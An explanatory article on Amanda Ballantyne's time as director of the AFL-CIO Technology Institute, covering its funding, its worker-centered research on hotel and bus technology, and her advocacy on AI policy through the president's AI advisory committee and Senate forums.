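# Amanda Ballantyne as Director of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute

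## Who is Amanda Ballantyne, and what is the AFL-CIO Technology Institute?

Amanda Ballantyne is the former director of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a Washington organization that studies workplace technology and represents workers' interests in it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, launched the institute in January 2021 and hired Ballantyne to build it. She had left the post by October 2025, and two other people have led the institute since. She is now Senior Fellow for Workers and Technology at New America, a Washington think tank, according to its page *Amanda Ballantyne*.

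### From labor organizing to small business

Ballantyne started out as a labor organizer. She also worked for Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, and Free Press, which campaigns on media and internet policy, according to The Forge's *Amanda Ballantyne*, a short biography from before she joined the AFL-CIO. She studied at Smith College and then earned a law degree from the University of Washington. The official biographies don't date her degrees, but InfluenceWatch, a site on which the conservative Capital Research Center profiles mostly left-leaning groups and people, dates them to 2002 and 2012. It cites her LinkedIn page, so the dates are probably right. It also says she worked for two unions, the Communications Workers of America and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU).

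In 2013 she took over the Main Street Alliance, a national network that recruits small-business owners to speak for themselves on public policy. Its positions on labor, immigration and the economy lean left. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Ballantyne became a prominent critic of the Paycheck Protection Program, which made federal loans to help small firms keep staff on the payroll. According to InfluenceWatch, she argued that the program favored "well-connected, well-banked businesses" over truly small and minority-owned ones, and she backed a rival bill aimed at the smallest firms.

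Moving from the Alliance to a union federation was a small change in practice, even though the Alliance's members are business owners, many of them employers, and unions exist to bargain with employers. She had begun in unions, and the Alliance often wanted the same laws that unions did. In both jobs, her method was to find the people who live with a problem and get them in front of whoever writes the rules. Technology was newer to her. Her published biographies mention no technical training, and Free Press is the closest they come to technology policy. She also gave up some authority, since she had overseen every field office at the Alliance, but the unions she now had to persuade did not report to her.

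### What the AFL-CIO can and cannot require

The AFL-CIO is a federation of self-governing unions, called affiliates. It had 63 affiliates with nearly 15 million workers in 2025, according to an AFL-CIO press release from that year. Biographies of Ballantyne from her time as director give lower figures, such as 57 unions and 12.5 million workers. Much of the difference comes from SEIU, which rejoined in January 2025 after twenty years outside the federation.

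Affiliates elect their own officers and do their own collective bargaining, negotiating binding contracts with employers. A warehouse workers' union might bargain for a clause that forbids the company from firing anyone based on scanner data alone. The federation's constitution requires affiliates to pay dues for each member and to follow its procedures when two of them fight over the same workers. The federation can suspend or expel a union that breaks the rules, but it cannot order an affiliate to strike, demand a clause on AI, or reject a bad one. An affiliate that dislikes the federation's direction can leave, as SEIU and the Teamsters did in 2005.

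The Executive Council steers the AFL-CIO between conventions. In 2026, the Machinists' union (IAM) described the council as the two top officers and 55 vice presidents. The Technology Institute could only advise the affiliated unions and teach them what it learned about software at work, and it was up to the affiliates to put that advice into a contract.

The idea for the institute came from the AFL-CIO Commission on the Future of Work and Unions, a group of union leaders from different sectors that developed a strategy in 2019 for responding to changes in work. Creating the institute was one of the commission's core recommendations, according to the institute's job notice *Policy Advisor on Industrial and Tech Policy* (2023). Pooling expertise makes sense because a hotel union and a teachers' union may encounter similar scheduling software in the same year, and neither is likely to have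 anyone on staff who can analyze how it works.

The AFL-CIO announced the institute and Ballantyne's appointment on January 11, 2021. Campbell (2021) reported in *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace* that the institute was meant to give workers more say in how automation and AI affect their jobs. Liz Shuler, then the federation's secretary-treasurer, said it would become "a hub for skills and knowledge". Shuler became president that August, after Richard Trumka died, and Ballantyne served as her strategic adviser while also running the institute.

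### Legal status and money

The institute is a separate nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the section for charities. The AFL-CIO itself falls under 501(c)(5), the section for labor organizations. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts, and private foundations can fund one much more easily, but it must stay out of election campaigns and keep its lobbying within limits. In the year to June 2024, the institute spent $34,886 on lobbying, well below its allowance of $281,677, according to the tax return republished by the nonprofit data site Siviq.

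The institute is separate from the AFL-CIO but not independent of it. Shuler was the institute's president, and Fred Redmond, the federation's secretary-treasurer, was its treasurer. In its 2024 return, the institute reported three voting board members and classed none of them as independent. An AFL-CIO fundraising email described the institute as belonging to the AFL-CIO and called it "the labor movement's think tank", which is fair if "the labor movement's" is taken literally, since the institute does its research on behalf of unions.

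The institute grew quickly. The figures below come from tax filings that Grantable's *Afl-cio Technology Institute* compiles. The last column includes only the grants that the AFL-CIO itself reported making.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end | Grants from the AFL-CIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $895,804 | $218,266 | $724,639 | $895,804 |
| 2023 | $3,572,196 | $1,256,215 | $3,143,618 | $1,600,000 |
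| 2024 | $6,281,798 | $2,670,935 | $6,787,361 | $1,675,000 |

All of the institute's funding in its first year came from the AFL-CIO. Its later funding is harder to trace. The institute's 2024 return attributes $5.3 million of its $5.6 million in contributions to "related organizations", but the AFL-CIO's grants cover less than a third of that year's contributions. The other $3.7 million or so from related organizations either came through other bodies in the AFL-CIO family or was money that the AFL-CIO and the institute accounted for differently.

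Some of it may be foundation money that came through a sister organization. The Ford Foundation gave at least one such grant, $250,000 in July 2022, to the AFL-CIO Working for America Institute for the Technology Institute's core support and research, according to InfluenceWatch. The Ford Foundation's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* lists a later grant made directly to the Institute, another $250,000 approved in September 2025 for general support. Affiliates gave small sums. The hotel workers' union Unite Here gave $10,000 in each of two years, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA paid $15,000 for a sponsorship.

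The balance of $6.8 million overstates how freely the institute could spend. Donors had restricted $3.95 million of its net assets to particular uses or periods, and a related organization owed it another $2.1 million under a cost-sharing agreement. (Those two amounts may overlap.)

### Staff and work under Ballantyne

The institute had two employees in its first tax year, according to the earlier return on Siviq, and 14 in the year to June 2024. By then Ballantyne had two deputy directors. One, Arohi Pathak, worked on turning federal spending on technology and manufacturing into good jobs, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Deputy Director, AFL-CIO Technology Institute*. The 2023 job notice was for a policy adviser in the same area. The adviser's work could include regional technology hubs, digital trade, and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor plants and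 research.

The institute's stated mission was research and education on "worker voice in the innovation economy". Worker voice means workers' ability to influence decisions about their work, including which technology is built and how it is used. Nurses have it when they help a hospital choose its staffing software and can get the settings changed afterwards. Much of the institute's work was on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate work. A delivery app does this when it picks which driver gets an order and then scores the driver's speed.

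Under Ballantyne, the institute ran education programs for unions and helped them take part in research, policy advocacy, bargaining with individual firms and apprenticeship training, according to *Amanda Ballantyne*, a biography from the NNCTA, a network of technology-assessment researchers. It also set up research partnerships with universities and made small grants. Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* lists grants of $50,000 each to Unite Here, SAG-AFTRA and a teachers' union body in Illinois for a "Platform Research Project", along with two unnamed recipients. The institute's grants for the year to June 2023 totaled $250,000, which is consistent with five grants of that size. Ballantyne sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, and the AFL-CIO and Microsoft (2023) announced a partnership on AI during her tenure.

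The best-documented training from Ballantyne's institute is an online course for union representatives, "Bringing Workers' Voice into Technology and Employment Strategies". The institute developed it with Thomas Kochan, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management who has spent his career on employment relations. In MIT Sloan's *With AFL-CIO, Kochan to Launch Course on Technology’s Impact*, Kochan said unions usually get to negotiate over a technology's effects long after the company has made the key decisions about it. He wanted representatives involved "in the earliest design stages", and thought few would manage it without training. Ballantyne said the course would help local leaders develop strategies so that new technology "benefits workers and improves the quality of work."

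Kochan adapted an earlier public course with Meghan Perdue, a digital learning scientist at MITx, the university's online-course arm. A committee of AFL-CIO representatives worked on the design, and the Ford Foundation and two MIT programs paid for it. Anyone could enroll, but the course was meant for people who negotiate with employers. MIT Sloan published its account before the planned start in September 2022, so it describes what the partners intended but not how many representatives finished the course or whether any of them bargained differently as a result.

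The institute's most visible event was the annual Labor Innovation and Technology (LIT) conference, or LIT Summit. The institute spent $325,934 on conferences and meetings of all kinds in the year to June 2024, about an eighth of its total spending, and sponsors covered $167,000 of that. At the 2025 summit, Ballantyne moderated a panel of leaders from the AFL-CIO's state federations in Wisconsin, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Washington, according to the program, SAG-AFTRA's *Building a Ground Game* (2025).

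For much of this time she had two jobs. According to InfluenceWatch, in July 2022 she also became director of the Working for America Institute, another AFL-CIO nonprofit, which brings unions, employers and public agencies together on job training and apprenticeships, mainly in manufacturing. That institute's biography of her, *Amanda Ballantyne*, gives both titles. In its tax return for the year to June 2022, the Technology Institute reported that she worked 40 hours a week for it. Two years later, during its fastest growth, it reported 20 hours, with another 20 for related organizations. It paid her nothing directly in either year, because her salary came from the AFL-CIO side.

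### Who came after her

The program of the 2025 LIT Summit still listed Ballantyne as executive director. By August of that year, an advertisement for a new head of the Working for America Institute was online, which suggests that she was leaving both posts at around the same time. By October, Ed Wytkind was interim executive director of the Technology Institute, and the AFL-CIO identified him by that title when it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, its first set of principles on the technology. The Stand (2025), a labor news site in Washington State, reported the launch that month.

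She therefore left between the 2025 summit and October 2025. Neither she nor the AFL-CIO appears to have published the month or the reason. The advertisement for her successor, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute's *Executive Director*, was also online by October and doesn't explain the vacancy. The board wanted someone to lead the institute "in its next phase", with a strong record of fundraising and of "diversifying revenue streams", which makes sense given how much of the institute's money came from organizations connected to the AFL-CIO.

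Wytkind, a former president of the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, had been on the staff team that managed the Commission on the Future of Work and Unions and then helped to launch the institute, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Senior Advisor, AFL-CIO and AFL-CIO Technology Institute*. The institute also paid a consultancy called EW Strategies $140,031 in the year to June 2024, and Jobs to Move America's *Ed Wytkind* lists him as that firm's president. Owen Herrnstadt, formerly chief of staff to the Machinists' president, took the interim job at the Working for America Institute, according to that institute's *Owen Herrnstadt*.

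The permanent appointment came in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported on the 23rd, in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*, that Lauren McFerran was the new executive director. Unlike Ballantyne, who had come to the job from organizing and advocacy, McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on unions and bargaining in most private workplaces and decides what employers must bargain over.

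Some web pages still describe Ballantyne as the Technology Institute's director. The NNCTA and the Working for America Institute both have undated biographies online that give her old titles. Data & Society, a research institute she advises, has a page called *Amanda Ballantyne* with the heading "Senior Fellow, New America", but its text says in the present tense that she directs the Technology Institute.

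## Why did she want workers involved in designing technology, and does the evidence support her?

Ballantyne wanted workers to have a say while engineers are still designing a technology, before an employer buys it and leaves the union to bargain over the effects. She called this worker-centered research and development, meaning research that draws on workers' needs and experience, through their unions, from a technology's first design to its use on the job. She had good evidence that workers know things designers miss, but much less that consulting them leads to better technology. Her two main cases came from researchers who partnered with her institute or with an AFL-CIO union.

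She made the case in a 2022 essay, 2023 comments to the Senate and a 2024 article. The article, *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, appeared in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. She wrote it with Crystal Weise and Jodi Forlizzi, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how people work with computers.

### The argument

Her starting point was that people choose which technologies to build and how to use them. New technologies "do not fall from the sky", as Ballantyne, Woodall and colleagues put it in *Crafting an Innovation Ecosystem That Works for Working People* (2022). They argued that a few large technology companies and universities drive the choices and impose the results on workers without asking them. (One of the essay's authors was Ed Wytkind, later her interim successor.)

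She and her co-authors also argued that workers should have a voice in taxpayer-funded research because they help pay for it. They put that funding at about $200 billion in 2022, but only $1.75 billion of it, less than 1 percent, was for AI research outside defense. Public grants therefore give limited influence over AI in particular. A private vendor built the hotel software that became one of her main examples, and no condition on a research grant would have stopped a hotel from buying it.

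Ballantyne argued that workers are experts in their own jobs and often the first to see where a tool will fail. Leaving them out of the design process can harm jobs, as when hospitals use remote monitoring equipment to replace skilled nurses with less-skilled staff. It can also harm the product, because people distrust and avoid a tool that doesn't fit their work. Unions, in her account, can gather workers' knowledge and share it with researchers, companies and public agencies. This reasoning was behind both her proposals for federal research funding and the agreement with Microsoft.

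Most American workers don't belong to a union, so involving workers through unions leaves most of them out. *Take the Mic* (2025), a report on worker voice by the advocacy group TechEquity, has a separate chapter on models for workers who are not yet in unions.

The argument for involving workers mixes two claims. The first is that people who pay for a technology and have to live with it deserve a say in it. This is a claim about fairness, so no experiment could refute it, and it would hold even if their advice made the product slightly worse. The second is that technology works better when workers help design it, which is a factual claim and needs evidence. It also leaves open whom the technology works better for, and her hotel example shows how much that matters.

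### Hotel housekeeping software

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and several other universities, working with the hotel union UNITE HERE, studied an app that many hotels use to assign rooms to housekeepers. The researchers included Forlizzi and the union's Ben Begleiter. They call the app "UpKeep" to protect the vendor and the participants. Before hotels had the app, a housekeeper got her list on paper and cleaned the rooms in whatever order she liked. In many hotels the app now sets the order and may put a VIP's room first, wherever that room is.

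The numbers in this example are invented. A housekeeper has three rooms on the fourth floor (401, 402 and 403) and three on the ninth (901, 902 and 903). Guests have left 401, 403, 901 and 903, and each of these checkout rooms takes 40 minutes to clean. The guests in 402 and 902 are staying, so those rooms take 20 minutes each. Moving the cart between floors takes 5 minutes. A VIP is waiting for 901, and the next most important guest is waiting for 401.

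| | Guest priority only | Floor by floor, VIP first |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 901, 401, 903, 403, 902, 402 | 901, 902, 903, 401, 402, 403 |
| Floor changes | 5 | 1 |
| Most checkout rooms in a row | 4 | 2 |
| Room 901 ready after | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Room 401 ready after | 85 minutes | 145 minutes |
| All rooms done after | 225 minutes | 205 minutes |

Under the priority ranking, she spends 20 more minutes pushing a cart. The amount of heavy cleaning is the same, but she does all of it at the start, with no lighter room in between. An experienced housekeeper would probably see the second order at once, and the VIP would be no worse off. But the guest for 401 would wait an hour longer, and a hotel might care more about that than about her 20 minutes.

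In *Statement to the US Senate*, Forlizzi (2023) reported that housekeepers told researchers the software sent them up and down the building with carts weighing 200 to 300 pounds and gave them several checkout rooms back to back. She had heard "again and again" that the software "wastes my time."

Spektor, Fox and colleagues give the fuller account in *Designing for Wellbeing* (2023). Between 2020 and 2022 they spoke with 75 housekeepers, all of them women and union members. Sixty-nine took part in three 90-minute workshops on how the app had changed their work, and the researchers then held follow-up interviews.

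Five women who knew the app especially well then each had two one-hour prototyping sessions with the researchers over ten weeks. In the first, she described her workarounds and the features she wanted, and the researchers turned these into mock-up screens. In the second, she looked at her own designs and the other women's and talked through what would happen if she used them at work.

All of them wanted to choose the order of their rooms. They also wanted a way to record that a room was unfinished because linen had run out, and a short note from the supervisor whenever an extra rush room was added. One suggested that the app stop managers from assigning more checkout rooms than the union contract allows, so the researchers drew a screen where the "assign room" button goes gray at the limit.

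The most telling result was that the women rejected a button for refusing an extra room, an idea they had liked at first. When they saw it on the screen, they realized that nobody could press it without risking her job, and that a coworker would end up with the room anyway. A designer working alone could easily have built that button and counted it as a gain for workers. The researchers also noted that records of all the unofficial tasks housekeepers do for guests might help in a grievance, but managers could use them to look for idle time.

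The sessions brought out knowledge that the designers lacked, but they don't show that the new designs work, because the study ended with mock-ups. The sample was also unusual, because union leaders and analysts recruited the participants, many of whom were shop stewards or organizers. The researchers acknowledged that housekeepers who struggle with the app might need quite different things. Because they worked remotely during the pandemic, the researchers also couldn't see how each hotel had set up the app, or tell whether a complaint came from a missing feature or a lack of training.

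Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, avoided some of those problems by visiting one unionized West Coast hotel for three days in May 2023. They interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers, several managers and the dispatcher who assigns rooms. Housekeepers there could choose the order in which they cleaned rooms. The union had won that right in its contract, and the hotel complied by giving every room the same priority score. A housekeeper could keep pressing "come back later" until she reached the room she wanted. Managers still enforced the order for VIP rooms.

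The app caused trouble even there. Housekeepers had to type in English with wet or gloved hands, and phones ran out of power in the middle of a shift. One woman who didn't read English well had memorized that the third box on the screen was for the lamp and the fourth for the television. But the app's records sometimes helped workers. In one case, a manager used them to clear a bellman whom a guest had blamed for a missing suitcase. The researchers did not measure speed or injuries and made no claim about cause and effect.

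The two papers differ on whether the app let housekeepers choose the order of their rooms, the feature they wanted most. In 2023 the team wrote that it did, but that most hotels had left the setting off. In 2025 they wrote that the app didn't support this directly, and that the contract had made a workaround possible. On either account, ignorance of what housekeepers wanted was not the main obstacle. Hotels earn a lot from repeat guests, so they want an app that gets a VIP's room ready first. That fits Ballantyne's point about choices better than it fits the idea that the software went wrong because nobody had asked the housekeepers. Asking them was useful, but they regained control of their room order because their union could make the hotel agree to it.

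### Bus automation

Carnegie Mellon also worked with the Technology Institute and two transit unions, the Transport Workers Union and the Amalgamated Transit Union, on what automation would mean for bus drivers. In Issues in Science and Technology, Ballantyne and her co-authors wrote that drivers shared their expertise with the researchers from 2021 to 2023. They cited a "resulting" 2022 white paper for the conclusion that automated transport "cannot replace human drivers' many roles", even if it is technically feasible.

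That is stronger than what the researchers wrote, because it turns a forecast with exceptions into a flat statement of what machines can't do. In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (2022), Martelaro, Fox and colleagues judged that buses and vans would be "highly likely to continue to require skilled human operators", but they expected fully automated vehicles in some niches, such as slow shuttles, dedicated lanes and quiet roads. Forlizzi was an author of both the paper and the stronger statement, which makes a misreading a less likely explanation for the change.

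The white paper is also weak evidence for the value of consulting drivers, because it reviews existing research, crash reports and policy and includes no new interviews. The team held its group interviews with bus operators in a separate study, according to *Co-Designing Safety-Enhancing ADAS with Transit Operators* (2024), a later report on driver-assistance systems.

The review makes a decent case for keeping a trained person on board. Drivers help passengers with disabilities, and the industry had no standard for wheelchair ramps and restraints that work without a driver. Buses are also already very safe, with about 40 occupant deaths a year in the United States, compared with 23,000 in cars and other light vehicles. People travel much farther by car, but the death rate per mile is also far lower on buses. Replacing the driver can therefore improve safety less on buses than in cars.

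Martelaro and colleagues worried most about partial automation, where software does the routine driving and a person, whose skills may be rusty, has to take over in the hardest moments. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck backed slowly into an automated shuttle that had already stopped for it. The attendant, an experienced bus driver, had no time to switch to manual control and move the shuttle out of the way.

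Martelaro told Streetsblog USA in *Will Autonomous Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* (2022) that he thought buses without drivers were "quite far away". Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco when the white paper came out, and Waymo has since introduced them in several more American cities, so it is hard to argue that software can't handle ordinary city traffic. A full-size bus is harder to automate because it is heavier, stops among pedestrians and carries strangers who may need help or start a fight. The Federal Transit Administration (2024) found that the technology had progressed since 2018 but that transit agencies still needed more research and guidance before deciding what to deploy. Vans look more exposed to automation than buses, and the white paper covered both.

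Later work with drivers gives Ballantyne better support than the paper she cited. For *At the Breaking Point*, Tang, Akridge and colleagues (2025) had bus operators keep diaries of what happened when their equipment failed. Radios went dead, GPS lost track of the bus, fare machines broke, and some drivers used their own phones in emergencies. An engineer who knew only how the systems were supposed to work could miss most of this. The team has also been designing tools with drivers. One idea, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner With Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology*, is an app that would let passengers with disabilities ask for help before they board.

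Ballantyne and her co-authors went further and suggested that transit workers could have warned robotaxi makers about problems such as cars blocking first responders and, in one case, dragging a pedestrian. The claim about first responders is plausible, since bus drivers deal with fire engines and police hand signals every week, but it is unclear whether they would have foreseen a car dragging someone.

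### Telephones, electricity and trade

The 2024 article calls the telephone industry a "prime example" of what happens when workers are involved. In the 1940s, operators wrote out billing records by hand. Phone companies then introduced automatic billing with punch cards. According to the article, the operators kept their jobs because unions and employers trained them to run the new machines.

Telephone operators as a whole fared much worse. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied AT&T's move to mechanical switching, which let callers connect without an operator. The company installed it in more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women who came of age before and after their city switched. They also tracked individual operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working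 women, in cities that switched during the decade and in cities that didn't.

Feigenbaum and Gross wrote in the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Later generations of young women found work in offices and lower-skill services instead, so their overall employment held up. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that the women who already had the jobs were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

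This makes the industry a strange choice for her main example, because the change she leaves out had already eliminated most of the operators' jobs in the places it reached. It doesn't refute the billing story, which concerns a different machine in a later decade.

The history also bears on her argument about buses. Besides connecting calls, operators gave out information, handled emergencies and kept track of billing time. AT&T still replaced them, though slowly. Inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company did not begin its decades-long conversion until the late 1910s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). A job with many parts is hard to automate, but that may only delay its automation.

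Her electrification example is more encouraging but harder to check. She and her co-authors credited unions with making early electrical systems much safer and more efficient, and singled out the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers for its influence on standards at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency. They gave no accident or cost figures, so the size of the union's contribution is unclear. Safe wiring is also an easy case because electricians, utilities and customers all want it, whereas people at the hotel didn't agree on who should wait.

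Ballantyne and her co-authors warned that without the right policies, AI could eliminate many jobs, as "misguided free trade policies" had over forty years. That may be a reason for government to act, but it offers little support for involving workers in research and development, since the job losses from imports did not happen because engineers failed to consult workers.

### Technology built with and without workers

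To test whether worker involvement makes technology better, researchers would have to compare similar workplaces. For example, they could compare hotels using a room-assignment app that housekeepers had helped to design with hotels using the standard one, and track cleaning time, injuries, staff turnover and how long guests waited. None of the hotel and bus studies above made such a comparison. They collected workers' accounts and ideas, which is a sensible start but can't show how much difference the ideas would make.

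Ballantyne's article cites one study that makes a comparison, covering industrial robots in 14 industries over 16 years. Workers with some control over the robots felt more competent and closer to their coworkers than workers in less operational roles. But this finding concerns control over robots in daily use, which workers can have without having helped design anything. The study also measured how people felt about their jobs rather than how well the robots performed.

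Forlizzi made a commercial argument to the Senate, saying that nearly 85 percent of companies' AI projects fail before deployment and almost 40 percent of the rest fail afterwards. Her footnote for those numbers leads to a newspaper story about layoffs at Amazon, so they deserve little weight. Her list of causes is more useful. Some projects fail because the model isn't good enough or the product never earns back its cost, and workers could do little about either. Others fail because they don't benefit their intended users. She put most healthcare AI in that group, since clinicians don't use tools that don't help them. Early advice from users could plausibly save some of those projects.

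Newer research on algorithmic management supports her diagnosis more than her remedy. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that gains in managerial efficiency often come at the expense of workers' autonomy and well-being, though careful implementation may reduce some of the harm. It also covers five experiments on being managed by software, including live sessions with a manager built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under the software. If people dislike having a program as their boss, improving its interface will only partly help, and workers may want to decide whether the employer uses it at all.

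## What did she ask the federal government to do about AI, and what came of it?

Ballantyne asked federal officials to protect workers from harmful uses of AI and to include unions in publicly funded research. Officials often listened to her, and in September 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, signed an agreement with her institute. But none of this gave workers rights they could enforce against employers, and much of it depended on the Biden administration, which left office four months later.

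### The president's AI committee

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee advises the president on subjects including American competitiveness, the AI workforce and legal rights, but no agency has to follow its advice. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in April 2022, for three-year terms. Twelve worked for technology companies, including James Manyika of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Ballantyne was the only member from a labor organization. She later co-chaired the working group on AI in work and the workforce and joined a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, according to the membership list in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025).

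NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) recommended 24 actions, six of them under the heading of supporting the American workforce. One was to modernize federal labor market data, four were about finding and training AI staff for the government, and one was to make immigration easier for skilled technology workers. None of the six dealt with how private employers use AI on their staff.

Ballantyne and three other members added their own statement, *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). The other three were Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society; Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the company Vera; and Frank Pasquale, a law professor. The four welcomed many of the recommendations but objected that the committee had dealt with immediate, tactical problems without committing itself to a set of values. They wanted it to base its work on a rights-based framework like the Blueprint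 for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022.

A rights-based framework starts with what a person is owed. If software recommends firing a warehouse worker, she should know that it did and be able to appeal to a human, even if the software is right about most people. The committee listed ideas like these among its core beliefs and cited the Blueprint, but its first recommended action was to promote a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks. The four thought that mentioning the Blueprint was "insufficient" and that civil and human rights should come before corporate concerns.

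They wanted Congress to start with a comprehensive data privacy law, then provide for public-interest audits of AI systems and remedies for harms. They wanted the committee itself to address policing, AI systems that imitate people, and low-wage workers whom employers increasingly use algorithms to hire, fire and monitor. They also asked for more public debate, so that people could see where the members disagreed.

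Her requests about procedure were largely met. The committee held three public meetings in its first year and nearly one a month in its second. The law enforcement subcommittee also got its members, though they were approved so soon after the statement that the process was probably already under way. In October 2023, the committee recommended a "rights-respecting" way of using the federal risk framework.

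Worker protection moved more slowly. According to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024), Ballantyne's working group planned to take up worker protections and their enforcement. It also wanted to shift the focus from training people in AI tools to a "just transition" to AI-assisted work. By October 2024, this had led to a set of proceedings on just transitions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which supports the committee, files these under "non-decisional documents" in *NAIAC*, its list of the committee's papers up to January 2025. It offers copies only on request. No recommendation on the list has a title about employers using AI to manage staff.

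The committee had more success with advice about how the government should organize itself. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matches the committee's earlier proposals with parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, such as a chief AI officer in each agency and a White House AI council. This doesn't prove that the committee's advice led to those provisions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

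### The statement on existential risk

Also in October 2023, the committee published a two-sentence statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The members wrote in NAIAC's *Statement* (2023) that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or draw attention away from its potential benefits.

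The statement doesn't deny the risk. NAIAC's *Findings* (2023), from the same month, called the potential dangers of unchecked AI development "vast" and included global security among the things at stake. But the statement is lopsided. It warns against letting existential risk displace present harms but not against the reverse, and the members offered no evidence that any displacement was happening. At least one outside group had been pressing them to look further ahead. On October 18, according to its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the Center for AI Policy reminded the committee that its charter covers "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match or outperform people at a very wide range of tasks.

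The next day, the committee held its only listed meeting that month. The official notice, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), lists the meeting's purpose as reporting findings and identifying recommendations, so the members probably approved the statement there. NIST files the statement with the non-decisional documents, separate from the formal recommendations.

The statement is the committee's and doesn't show what Ballantyne herself thought. The committee took roll-call votes at some meetings, and the February 2024 minutes list each member's vote (Ballantyne is marked as not present), but the published statement includes no record of individual votes. Her joint statement with Haven and the others, six months earlier, was mostly about harms that researchers had already identified. It is compatible with the committee's position but doesn't mention existential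 risk.

### The White House and the Senate

In July 2023, the White House (2023) listed Ballantyne among the participants in a listening session on AI with union leaders. The administration had recently asked the public for information on how automated surveillance and management affect workers, and her institute had helped brief unions on the request.

On October 24 of that year, she took part in the second AI Insight Forum, which focused on innovation. It was one of a series of closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held with outside experts. Other participants included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, according to Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Forlizzi also took part. Ballantyne asked the senators to involve workers while technology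 is still being designed.

After three hours, Schumer found a consensus that "government has to be involved on AI", as he put it in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. A union official and a venture capitalist could agree on that and still want very different laws. The Senate AI Working Group drew on the forums, which had more than 150 participants in all, for a policy roadmap. The roadmap advised Congress but created no new rights.

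Ballantyne does not appear to have testified at any congressional hearing on AI. The closest equivalent is a written statement from the Technology Institute, which Senator John Hickenlooper entered into the record of a Senate subcommittee hearing he chaired on September 25, 2024, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025). The four witnesses came from an association of human-resources managers, LinkedIn and two organizations that promote AI education, and none spoke for a union.

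That statement is in the name of the whole AFL-CIO. The federation wanted the Department of Labor to be heavily involved in promoting and enforcing AI rules, and it wanted Congress to remove legal obstacles to forming unions. It also asked for policies requiring that a technology's effects on workers be considered, and the harmful ones reduced, before it is used. The hearing was about preparing workers for AI, and the federation objected that preparation would not be enough. This was a good objection, since training doesn't help a worker whose employer monitors her too closely. But the witnesses talked mainly about training, and nobody was there to argue the federation's side.

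### The 2024 proposals

Ballantyne set out her requests most fully in her 2024 article for Issues in Science and Technology. She and her co-authors wanted federal agencies to require research grant recipients to partner with labor. A university team seeking public money to develop a hospital robot, for instance, might have to bring in a nurses' union.

The CHIPS and Science Act already requires the NSF to bring workers' perspectives into its programs by partnering with labor organizations, according to the article. But that duty falls on the agency, so a professor with an NSF grant could still finish the project without talking to a union. Their proposal would have extended the duty to the professor.

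They also pointed to the federal program for regional technology hubs, which had $504 million to spend. The program requires each hub to involve labor or workforce training organizations, so a hub could presumably meet the requirement with a training provider and no union.

The article also requests money for partnerships because they take staff and time. Under this proposal, science agencies would reward companies for working with unions and let universities and unions spend grant money on the administration and operations of a partnership.

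Shalin Jyotishi, who runs an initiative on the future of work at New America, liked the goal but doubted that research bodies could carry it out. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Workers and Technology*, a set of responses to the article, he predicted the same roadblocks that had met earlier efforts to involve the public in science. He wrote that universities, companies and national laboratories are "not equipped with the skills, incentives, and resources" to work with the public on designing technology. He called the funding idea "sensible" and suggested starting with pilots, perhaps by adapting existing NSF programs.

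One of his models was a project by the NSF and his organization to help community colleges take part in regional technology programs. It began with a $3 million grant from an outside funder, according to New America (2024). The project had just started, and only part of it involved working with unions. It shows how an agency might build an institution's abilities, but not whether unions and researchers would produce better technology together.

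The proposed funding would address Jyotishi's point about resources and some of his point about skills. A university could hire someone who knows how to run a workshop with bus drivers, and a union could hire someone who understands research grants. The funding would do less to change incentives, because professors advance largely by publishing, and a year spent earning a union's trust may produce no papers. Requiring grant recipients to have a labor partner would give professors a reason to spend that year, though some would no doubt find a partner in name only. The funding and the requirement would therefore work much better together than separately.

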